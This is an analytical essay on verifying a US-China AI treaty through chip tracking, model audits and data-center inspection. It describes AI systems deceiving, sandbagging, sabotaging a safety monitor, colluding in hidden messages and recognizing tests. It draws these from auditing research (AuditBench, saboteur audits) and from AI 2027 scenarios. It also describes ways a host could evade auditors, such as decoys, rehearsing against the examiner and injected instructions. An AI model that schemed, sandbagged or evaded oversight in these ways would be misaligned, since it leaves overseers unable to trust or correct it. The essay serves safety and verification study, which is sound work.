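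The supplement's range is a share of the world's computing power, so Astral Codex Ten wrongly says the 98.5% means that the United States can be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China had 12% of the world's total, as *AI 2027* assumes for 2026, then 3 million hidden H100-equivalents would be about an eighth of everything China owned, and the median would be about a sixteenth. American inspectors would be right to find that alarming, but the plan would still work, because the speed of a secret project depends on how much computing power it has, not on how much else the country owns.

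By one calculation, a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and to gain a decisive advantage. *Plan A* gives a rule of thumb for such estimates: cutting a project's computing power by a factor of ten makes the explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Suppose half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise be doing AI research. The median secret project has about 1/67 of that, so if the rule holds that far, work that would take the whole world's AI industry a year would take the project about 26 years (10 to 44 across the interval).

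This is probably the most reassuring part of *AI 2040*, because it means the search doesn't have to be perfect. But the post says that the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The calculation holds only if a secret project has to do its own research. If it could steal a finished model, or train its own model on the answers of a more capable one (called distillation), it could skip years of work. *AI 2040* treats both preventing theft and agreeing on whether it can be prevented as open problems.

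Hidden chips also wear out, and one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most would break after about five years. A secret project that needs more than a decade would then have to replace its chips at least once, while both governments watched the factories under the treaty. The same commenter thought spies would have an over 70% chance of exposing a secret project if governments had dismantled the chip industry, but considered the plan in *AI 2040* more vulnerable to such projects.

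### How many chips are missing already?

The claim that sales records can locate nearly all chips is partly testable now, because the United States has for years restricted exports of advanced chips to China and tried to track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

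This seems far from 98.5%. The size of the gap is uncertain by a factor of more than five, although indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. The smuggling methods are simple. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes Chinese resellers who used foreign shell companies and relabeled chip shipments as tea or toys. One order reportedly contained $120 million worth of servers with 2,400 H100s.

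Some chip smuggling shows up in trade records. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That much money would buy fewer than 300 H100s at the price in the order CNAS describes. C4ADS wasn't trying to count every smuggled chip, but the difference between 300 and 660,000 gives some idea of how many can pass without leaving a trail that outsiders can follow.

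*AI 2040* proposes a treaty that would be much stricter than export controls. Sellers, buyers and intermediary governments have had little reason to help enforce export controls, whereas the treaty would open the whole industry's records to both sides and allow visits. Smugglers have also been supplying a market, so many of their chips may be in ordinary data centers that inspectors could walk into. And the total stock of chips grows so much by 2029 that even a million lost chips from 2025 would be a small fraction of it. These points seem right to me as far as percentages go, but the median secret project is only a little over twice the size of what Epoch thinks smugglers have already moved.

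### Small sites, decoys and better algorithms

A cheat can spread its chips across several sites. Developers can train a copy of the model at each site for many steps and then average the changes, which requires far less data exchange than synchronizing at every step. The *Mechanisms* report warns that sites with roughly 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. At the H100's power draw, 5,000 chips need about 6.5 megawatts.

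Many buildings are that size. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, counting only buildings labeled as data centers. Below 10 megawatts, the candidates include ordinary server rooms, factories and hospitals. The list of 1,000 sites might grow to 50,000, and a 2% false-alarm rate would then produce about 1,000 false alarms. For this reason, the survey considers the search for hidden capacity intractable as the size that matters falls.

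The host could also use decoys to create false alarms, without hiding its secret sites any better. If it put surplus chillers on 100 empty warehouses and the software flagged half of them, there would be 50 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real in the original example would drop from 18% to 6%. A treaty could forbid such decoys, as the SALT I agreement of 1972 forbade deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites, but someone would have to prove that the chillers were meant to deceive and were not just a bad investment.

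More efficient algorithms are a harder problem because they leave less to find, as do improvements in hardware. If hardware becomes 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, the work that took 130 megawatts of H100s would need less than 10 megawatts after about five and a half years, even without better algorithms.

### Arnold's objection

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could see how close the other was to superintelligence. He is responding to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under MAIM, each country would deter the other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, which only works if each can tell when the other is rushing.

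Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and had cost much less than its American rivals. He adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for intelligence agencies to notice, that the work goes on in many laboratories at once, and that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets.

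A false alarm or a missed project could be disastrous. If China bought chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistook this for a race to superintelligence, American sabotage might start a needless conflict. If American spies missed a new kind of model, China might win the race outright. Each side would also know that the other was nervous, which would give both a reason to strike early.

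The best reply is that compliance with a treaty on chips is easier to check than a rival's research progress. Under MAIM, a state has to judge how advanced its rival's research is, while under *AI 2040* it has to find out whether the rival has many chips outside the monitored sites. Inspectors don't need to recognize a major new algorithm if nobody has enough hidden chips to exploit it. They also have more time, because building a data center and filling it with chips takes much longer than having an idea.

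DeepSeek's history partly supports this reply. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the investment firm that DeepSeek came from, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, all of them major technology companies. High-Flyer's founder talked about the chips in interviews. An analyst counting chips could have noticed High-Flyer years before R1, but might well have accepted the plausible explanation that an investment firm wanted them for trading.

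The reply works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips, so Arnold's point about algorithms is still serious. His worry about false alarms applies to any treaty, for the reasons in the base-rate example.

### Does better AI help the hider or the seeker?

AI helps the seeker most by examining more records than human analysts can. It might be able to compare every building in China with every permit, power line and shipping record. It could repeat the comparison every week and notice suspicious changes, such as a cold-storage warehouse adding a fourth substation. The hider would have to avoid mistakes for years, because a single one could expose the project.

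But a host can buy commercial satellite images of its own secret site, run its own detection software on them, and keep changing the building until the software no longer flags it. Arnold also expects AI to make disinformation more convincing. AI might also reduce the number of people who know about the project. The *Mechanisms* report rates spies, leaks and whistleblowers as usable within a year. A secret laboratory with 50 human employees has far fewer potential informants than one with 5,000.

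Better AI probably helps the seeker at first and the hider later. As long as dangerous AI needs hundreds of megawatts, the site is large, and software that searches images and records has a good chance of finding it. As chips and algorithms improve, the site shrinks until it looks like thousands of innocent ones, and better image analysis can't detect a difference that is no longer visible. The longer-term hope in *Plan A* is for other uses of AI, which it calls "silver bullet" technologies, namely lie detectors and AI auditing that preserves privacy, both of which would need the host's cooperation.

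A treaty would therefore work best if the parties searched for hidden chips early and then controlled the supply of new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if no new chips can escape monitoring, the parties need to search only when the agreement begins. The *Mechanisms* report also favors tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers. An AI analyst would be most valuable in the months around the signing, when it could help establish how many chips exist and which are missing.

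## Can an AI examine a rival's model and tell whether it keeps the rules?

Counting a rival's chips shows how large a model it could train, but finding out what it has trained requires examining the model itself. In a short episode of *AI 2027*, two governments try this and fail.

In the scenario's hopeful ending, American and Chinese diplomats meet in June 2028. Safer-4, the American superintelligent AI, strongly suspects that its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, only pretends to share its makers' aims. The American diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 designed and China can run in its own data centers. China has its older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests and ask how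 long it has been in charge of security in those data centers, but the conversation produces no agreement.

The Americans turn out to be right. A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China at all. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the message might consist of hints in public writing that only Safer-4 can decipher. Humans would have to take Safer-4's word for what the message says, and the Chinese government doesn't trust Safer-4.

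In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-5 builds the company a fake interpretability tool. The tool is accurate in every test case, but it falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because the staff can check the tool only on cases where they already know the answer, and a tool that is accurate on those cases will pass no matter how wrong its other reports are.

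Kokotajlo and colleagues made both stories up, so neither shows how likely such failures are. But both failures happened because the AI under suspicion controlled part of the examination, and real inspectors could face the same problem.

### Identity, abilities and aims

An inspecting state needs to know whether the model it is examining is the one the host really uses, what that model can do, and what its goals are. A host could be honest about one of these and cheat on another.

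The simplest way to cheat is to hand over a tamer model than the one in use. If trusted hardware recorded a cryptographic commitment to the weights during training, the inspector can check that the weights it receives match that commitment. It could also sample questions and answers from the data center's logs and check whether the examined copy gives the same answers under the same settings.

Matching weights may still not be enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviors for an AI auditor to find. They put each behavior into a small add-on to an existing model, trained a second add-on to stop the model from admitting the behavior, and merged the two. A host could keep such add-ons separate and hand over the model without them. The researchers also gave every model a standing instruction that it was "PRISM-4", a fictional AI, and half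 the models had learned their behavior from documents about PRISM-4. An inspector with the weights but not the instruction might never see the behavior. The inspector would therefore need the whole system, including the instructions and tools the host gives the model.

Abilities are easier to prove than to rule out. A model that produces a working design for a pathogen has shown that it can. If it fails, it may be unable to, the host may have trained it to fail, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) for reasons of its own. A treaty that caps model capability gives the host a reason to want a low score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, tested whether auditors could identify sandbagging models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to outputs alone was not enough.

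In *AI 2027*, an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to copies of its successor, Agent-4, and finds that they get better at some safety research. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing badly and the noise interfered. Agent-4 expected this test and also underperforms on a few unrelated tasks to try to spoil the comparison, but it guesses wrong about which tasks the researchers will use. To run this test, an inspector would need a copy of the model whose internal workings it could alter.

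Aims are the hardest thing to check, because a model with forbidden aims can behave perfectly for as long as that serves them. The host may not know its model's aims either. In June 2028, China has sincerely misjudged its own AI, so both governments would gain from an honest test. That wouldn't be true if China had trained the model to conceal a weapons ability. The examiner may therefore face a dishonest host, a dishonest model or both, and the difference matters a great deal because a host that fears its own model can help to catch it.

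### What each kind of access reveals

The more an examiner can see, the more it can find out, and the more the host risks giving away.

| What the host provides | What the examiner can do | What the inspecting state could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Test abilities and try to provoke forbidden behavior | What the model can do, plus answers it could use for distillation |
| Activations as well | Look for knowledge or plans that the answers leave out | Details of the model's design |
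| Weights as well | Add noise, retrain the model and test it without limit | The model itself |
| Training data as well | Search for material that could have taught a forbidden behavior | Much of the recipe for the next model |

An examiner that sees only the model's answers can still do more than ask questions. It can write the first few words of the model's reply and make the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. It can also make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue a passage of plain text outside any conversation. Developers who train a model to hide something mostly train its replies, so these methods sometimes reveal what was hidden. But the host has to let the examiner control the raw text that goes into the model, and an ordinary chat window doesn't allow that.

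Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can read them in several ways. A sparse autoencoder splits them into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government". A probe is a small detector that responds when activations resemble those associated with, for example, deception. An activation oracle is a second AI that describes the activations in words. Researchers can also change activations to steer a model, for example toward honesty.

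An examiner who has copies of a model from before and after a round of training can compare them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI agent inferred the subject of the training much more accurately by comparing the copies than by questioning the model. A treaty would have to require hosts to keep the earlier copy, because a cheating host would claim to have lost it.

A state would be reckless to give a rival's officials everything listed in the table. The hope is that an AI could use it all inside a sealed evaluation environment and report only what the states had agreed to disclose. This arrangement is worthwhile only if the AI can examine models well.

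### How well auditors find planted secrets

Researchers test this by training a model to have a secret and asking an auditor who doesn't know the secret to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind in March 2025. Their model had learned to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and they had also trained it to hide this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

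AI did worse at first. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, introduced three AI agents for this work. One investigated the model that the human teams had audited. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment* reports that it found the root cause in 10–13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of several investigations. Another agent built tests for particular behaviors, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors.

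Later that year, Anthropic tried the approach on models in which nobody had planted flaws. *Petri* (2025) describes an automated auditor that tested 14 leading models from 111 starting instructions and drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with human misuse. This is closer to what an inspector would do, but the results give little indication of how often the auditor would miss something, because nobody knows everything there was to find.

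Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, for example, had to repair a crashing safety monitor and did so by making it stop looking for deception. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and then Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs.

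The AI agent on its own exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost it when summarizing thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behavior. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

This result is awkward for a treaty because the best reason for using an AI examiner is that a person would remember the host's secrets, and this audit worked only because a person read the raw conversations. Better software could probably fix the summaries, since the agent had already scored the individual conversations well. False alarms may be harder to fix. Bowman put the chance that the harmless models were saboteurs below 50%, but he had found red flags in those models too. In an ordinary audit, the company would investigate such suspicions further,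 but under a treaty the inspecting state would have to decide whether to raise them with a rival government.

The saboteurs were also easy targets, because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide. *AuditBench* is a harder test. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviors, which include inventing citations, introducing flaws into the scoring rules used to train other AIs, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behavior appears in four models, because Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

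Their auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

- With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.
- It did best, at 58.0%, when a second AI wrote many plain-text passages for the model to continue.
- Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had weaker training in concealment.
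- It averaged 22.2% on the hardest group. These models had learned from example conversations, and their training had explicitly penalized admissions. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A cheating host would choose the training method that produced the hardest group, so 22% is a better guide than 58% to how this auditor would do against a cheating host. Even 22% may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models, each with a single behavior added by brief extra training, may be easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerges more diffusely. They also developed their tools on 12 similar models, while an inspector couldn't practice on a rival's models.

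The scoring also makes the auditing agent look better than it is, because it can count one correct accusation out of ten as a success. A real inspector with that record would soon be dismissed. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a model that had none.

Repeating the audit would help less than you would expect from the percentages. Ten independent audits of a model from the hardest group would succeed at least once about 92% of the time (1 − 0.778¹⁰), but the agent's failures cluster on certain traits. With chat alone, it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, whereas in one group of models it noticed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Ten audits with the same blind spot would produce a hundred guesses in total and still mostly miss the same things.

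A real inspector would also have some advantages. A state could afford a much stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, and wouldn't have to cut it off after 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), as the researchers did. More importantly, a treaty would list what it forbids. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had relevant evidence but couldn't work out what it pointed to, and they consider checking a hypothesis much easier than coming up with the right one. An inspector checking whether a model helps with pathogens would already have a hypothesis, but one looking for misaligned aims of an unknown kind would be almost as badly off as the agent.

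In all these experiments with planted secrets, the people who made the models wanted the audit to work. The closest thing to an inspection between rivals is an exercise in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's leading models and published the results. Anthropic said that OpenAI's findings had taught it about limitations in its own models, which gives a host good reason to welcome an examiner. But both companies had agreed to the exercise, and it covered models that were already public, while a treaty inspector would mostly care about the models that a state keeps to itself.

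### When a model recognizes the test

An examination is useful only if the model behaves during it as it would in deployment. As models become better at telling tests from deployment, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence that a model keeps the rules elsewhere.

For example, an employee in a test conversation pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release another AI model without permission, citing an emergency rule. In its private reasoning, the saboteur stated that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. It considered releasing the model because that could cause a security incident. But it also noted that if the situation was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It looked up the rule, found that it didn't exist, and refused. The refusal alone would have impressed an observer. The auditors could tell why the saboteur refused because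 they could read its reasoning, which a host might not share with inspectors.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognizes its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. The obvious remedy is to make tests out of real work. Treutlein and colleagues trained saboteur models on records of how Anthropic's staff use its models, and the saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside that kind of work. The researchers concluded that such saboteurs would be hard to tell from harmless models without realistic examples of that work. For a treaty inspector, those examples might be records of how a rival's army or weapons laboratories use AI, which the rival would be very reluctant to share.

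A host could also train a model to treat inspectors differently from everyone else. *AuditBench* includes similar models, which give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treat others normally. The auditor rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools for reading internals helped. It did much better when a second AI repeatedly made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that clue. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another, although neither version had the stronger training in concealment.

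The examination that finally works in *AI 2027* depends on the host's full cooperation. OpenBrain's researchers take saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the research is too complicated to explain, but since they can't communicate, they contradict one another when the questions become more detailed. Police use the same method on suspects, and it seems promising for AI because an examiner can question any number of copies. The method works less well if the host has time to coach the copies.

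### What interpretability can and can't prove

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda (2025) doubts that reading a model's internals will get around the problem, even though a model's thoughts may be harder to disguise than its words. He doesn't expect current lines of research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of checking the safety of superintelligent systems. Nanda works at Google DeepMind and helped found the branch of interpretability that studies the mechanisms inside models, so he has no obvious reason to understate what it can do.

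He argues first that the tools make errors, and that when one labels part of a model "deception", researchers usually have no independent way to check the label. OpenBrain's fake tool goes undetected for the same reason. Proving that something is absent is even harder, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception in 99% of a model can't rule out that it is in the other 1%.

Researchers are nowhere near understanding 99% of a model. A commenter on Nanda's post knew of no explanation that accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it tried to explain. Another commenter suggested that if researchers ever understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from that part and leave out the rest. Nanda thought this might help but doubted that it was practical. He also suspected that a superintelligence could hide something in the part that people believed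 they understood.

The results from *AuditBench* are consistent with his caution. Tools for reading or changing a model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations but had the weaker training in concealment, and slightly lowered the rate on models with the stronger training. Steering models toward honesty lowered the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which in a treaty dispute could be more dangerous than a missed violation.

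Nanda still recommends using interpretability, combined with tests of behavior, since he thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could get around those tests too. His strongest doubts are about superintelligence, and a treaty of the kind in *AI 2040* would begin with much weaker models. But he has become more pessimistic in general. Robert Wiblin, introducing a later interview with him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of interpretability "probably dead".

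Theoretical work in cryptography also suggests that a developer could plant a hidden behavior in a model that no practical inspection would detect.

Even a correct reading might not persuade anyone. A commenter who works on controlling untrustworthy AI was skeptical that researchers could convince others they had found a deceptive model without showing it behaving badly. In *AI 2027*, probes keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover in Agent-4, but everyone knows that probes give false alarms. OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The committee members have full access to their own model. A foreign government with a strong interest in the opposite conclusion would be harder to convince.

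Evidence is probably most persuasive when the accused state can reproduce it. If an examiner finds a prompt that makes a model design a weapon, the accused state can try the prompt on its own copy. Nobody has to trust the examiner or understand how it found the prompt. A clean result can't be checked this way, because rerunning the tests doesn't show what tests nobody thought of would find. So an AI examiner could do more to prove a violation than to certify compliance, even though honest states would want certification.

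A treaty could make certification easier by restricting what kind of model states may build. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to think in English. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but it can't plot much without its overseers noticing. It speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Two rivals might accept slower research if both had to accept it. The inspector would then have to check that the model's written reasoning was its real reasoning, which is a narrower problem than understanding the whole model but is still unsolved.

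### Whether an imperfect check would deter cheating

Arms control has never needed perfect inspections, because even a modest chance of being caught may deter a government from cheating if the consequences are bad.

Suppose a government gains *G* from a violation that goes undetected and loses *C* if the inspector accuses it. The inspector catches a violator with probability *p* and wrongly accuses an honest state with probability *f*. Honesty is the better choice when:

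(*p* − *f*) × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If *p* is 22%, the success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, and there are no false alarms, the penalty has to be about 3.5 times the gain. That seems achievable for small violations. If the inspector also accuses one honest state in ten, the penalty has to be 6.5 times the gain. If it accuses honest and dishonest states equally often, no penalty will deter anyone, because complying doesn't lower a state's risk of being punished. An inspector that rarely raises false alarms may therefore be better for a treaty than one that catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

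The gain might also be enormous. If a government believes that a secret model would give it permanent control of the world, it is hard to imagine a penalty 3.5 times as large as that gain. Imperfect checks would work better against violations that bring only a small advantage, such as a model slightly above the permitted ceiling.

A host could improve its odds of cheating undetected by rehearsing against the examiner. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models secretive by running an automated program that got them to confess, then training them not to. A government could do the same with any examiner it had a copy of. The two states therefore face a difficult choice, because the host will want to study the examiner in advance to make sure it doesn't steal anything, but studying it makes cheating easier.

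Storing a sealed copy of every model and examining it again later with better tools would restore some of the risk of getting caught. Anti-doping agencies do this with athletes' samples. A government could rehearse against this year's examiner but not against one built five years from now. The threat is weaker if the government expects that breaking the rules will have made it too powerful to punish by then.

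Deterrence also works only on a government that knows it is cheating. In June 2028, no penalty would have changed China's behavior, because China believed that DeepCent-2 was safe. To prevent that kind of disaster, the examiner has to be right about the model, and the host has to believe the examiner.

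## How would an AI inspection inside a rival's data center work?

Even a thorough test of one model reveals little about what the host's data centers do for the rest of the year. To check their daily operations, the inspecting state would have to look inside the buildings without learning the host's secrets.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such an inspection step by step. It assumes that the host's government and all its companies work together to hide violations, while the inspecting state's government and companies work together to steal the host's models. Cankaya presents the draft as a current best idea and asks specialists to point out errors. Nobody has built the whole system yet.

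Suppose a treaty lets each country run only the AI models on an approved list and forbids using them to design biological weapons. The host's data center answers requests from hospitals, universities and companies all day. One request comes from a government laboratory with a secret weapons program.

### Recording the work

The request enters the data center over an optical fiber with a network tap on it. The tap cuts the stream of bytes into pieces without identifying individual requests, and computes a cryptographic commitment, or fingerprint, of each piece. Only the fingerprints go to the inspecting state. The host keeps the original data and records which fingerprints belong to which request.

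The host has good reason to distrust a tap that its rival supplied. Cankaya proposes splitting the outgoing fiber so the host receives a copy of everything the tap sends. The host then computes the fingerprints from its own data, and if they match the copy, the tap has sent no other data. A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of its light, so the host's equipment receives the signal and sends it again as fresh light. The inspecting state gets a copy of this new signal to check that the host hasn't changed it.

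Both states can check the splitter with a microscope, because it is two strands of glass fused together. A modern chip would be much harder to verify. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The design therefore avoids any chip that both states would have to trust.

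Once the fingerprints have left, the host can't swap the laboratory's request for a harmless one. But it could try to keep the request off the tapped fiber, for example by sending it through the building's power lines. Cankaya recommends filters and jammers against this, and considers keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them.

Smuggling out a large model of ten trillion bits over a channel of one kilobit per second would take about 300 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of text per second, enough for a secret conversation with the model. According to Cankaya, how much forbidden work a host could do over such a channel is an unsolved question.

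### Drawing the sample

Checking every record would mean repeating all of the data center's work, so the inspecting state checks a random sample. It picks the sample only after it has the fingerprints, because a host that knew in advance which records would be checked could keep its violations out of them.

If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of drawing at least one violation is:

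1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1% of records break the rules, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have the same chance if they checked 300 records a day for ten days.

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 samples work as well for an enormous data center as for a small one. This keeps inspection manageable, but the sample can easily miss a violation that involves few requests. Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 AI chips might answer 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million. If the weapons laboratory sends only 1,000 requests a day, a daily sample of 3,000 has about a 1 in 5,700 chance of including one of them. After a year of daily inspections, the chance would still be only about 6%.

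Random sampling is good at catching violations that need a lot of computing, such as training a banned model or running a huge propaganda campaign, but bad at catching a small team that asks a few dangerous questions. The inspecting state could improve its odds by sampling some kinds of records more heavily, if the host listed each record's kind. However, a dishonest host would label the team's requests as routine.

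The 95% figure also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation it sees.

| Share of sampled violations that the auditor recognizes | Chance of catching at least one with 3,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 3,000 |
| Half | 78% | 6,000 |
| One in ten | 26% | 30,000 |

Taking more samples makes up for an auditor that misses violations at random, but it doesn't help if the host has found a disguise that works every time. If the auditor wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, it will also raise about three false alarms in 3,000 samples, as many as the real violations it would be likely to find.

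### Rerunning the work

Suppose the inspecting state happens to pick the laboratory's request. The host must then put the original record into a sealed evaluation environment. In Cankaya's design, this is a small set of computers, perhaps three racks, inside the host's data center, so the host's secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

The environment contains three separate computer clusters with different hardware and software. The host trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All three get the same data and run the same checks, and no result leaves the room unless all three clusters produce the same one.

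The clusters first compare the record with its fingerprint. If the record is missing or doesn't match, the host fails the inspection. The clusters then run the declared model on the same request and compare its answer with the recorded one. This would expose a host that had secretly used a more powerful, unapproved model.

The comparison is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya argues that the clusters can reproduce the original answer exactly if the host records a few details, such as its software versions and how many requests the chips processed together, and has demonstrated this on a small model.

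Rerunning requests on different hardware might be slow. One expert Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that imitating an AI chip on other hardware takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya's method imitates only the order of the arithmetic, so it may need less. Even at 10,000 times, rerunning 3,000 requests would take as much computing as 30 million ordinary ones, which is less than 0.2% of the day's work in Cankaya's example. The extra computing would matter more for training, where a single sample can involve far more computation.

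The inspecting state can also use a fast chip that it doesn't trust. It gives the chip the request but not the answer the host claims to have produced. Without that answer, a sabotaged chip can produce a match only by doing the computation.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace this part of the inspection by letting the host show mathematically that it ran a computation as declared, without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At that speed, 100 chips out of 200,000 could run enough proofs each day to show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of requests were false. Someone would still have to judge what the work was for, because the proofs only show what the chips computed.

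### Where the inspection needs an AI's judgment

At this point the inspectors know that the approved model received the laboratory's request and gave the recorded answer. They still don't know whether the request was part of a weapons program, because the text might look just like vaccine research.

Baker and colleagues compare three ways of making this kind of judgment.

- **Fixed tests** are programs that people write in advance. Both states can read them, but their authors have to foresee every kind of violation. A program that searches for the names of dangerous viruses would miss a laboratory that used code names.
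- **Human auditors** can follow up on what they find, but they remember the host's secrets. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of isolating volunteers physically.
- **AI auditors** can also choose new tests as they go, and the states can erase their memory afterward. Baker and colleagues think such auditors may become feasible, but find it unclear when they will be capable and reliable enough.

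An AI auditor reading the laboratory's request might notice that it makes more sense for a weapon than for a vaccine. It could ask for the laboratory's other requests from the same week, search them for the same code names, and check whether the answers together form a weapon design. A fixed program could run only the checks that someone had thought of beforehand.

Most of the inspection doesn't need this kind of judgment.

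| Step | What does it | Does it need an AI's judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting the traffic | Network taps | No |
| Choosing the sample | A random draw by the inspecting state | No |
| Matching records to fingerprints | Simple programs | No |
| Rerunning the computation | The three clusters | No |
| Checking that the model is on the approved list | A simple program | No |
| Judging what the work was for | An AI auditor | Yes |
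| Choosing follow-up tests | An AI auditor | Yes |
| Deciding whether a new model belongs on the list | An AI auditor or people | Yes |
| Releasing the verdict | Simple hardware that both states watch | No |
| Erasing the auditor's memory | A simple procedure | No |

This division lets the states settle most disputes by repeating a calculation. It also lets them start with the parts that need no AI judgment, such as checking a limit on the size of training runs.

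A few early AI auditors exist. Cankaya describes one that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. It reads measurements from chips, such as power use and temperature, and judges whether the chips were training a model or running one. This task is much easier than recognizing a disguised weapons program.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested something closer to the treaty auditor, an AI that examined the code behind 21 computer science papers and checked five properties of each, such as whether the code did what the paper described. The person asking the questions never saw the code. As a control, Rowstron also gave the auditor the wrong code for a paper, and reports that it told the wrong code from the right code. But a weapons laboratory would be trying to mislead the auditor, whereas a scientist who publishes code usually wants it to match the paper.

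The host could hide instructions in the files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron doesn't think a system can reliably keep such instructions out, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. Instead, the auditor and the host both sign a running fingerprint of everything the auditor reads, so the host can't later deny having shown it a malicious file.

This would deter a company that might have to produce the files in court, but it is less useful against a government. In Rowstron's design, only the host can decrypt the detailed audit record, and no court could force a major power to do so. A treaty would need its own rule, perhaps that refusing to decrypt the record counts as a violation.

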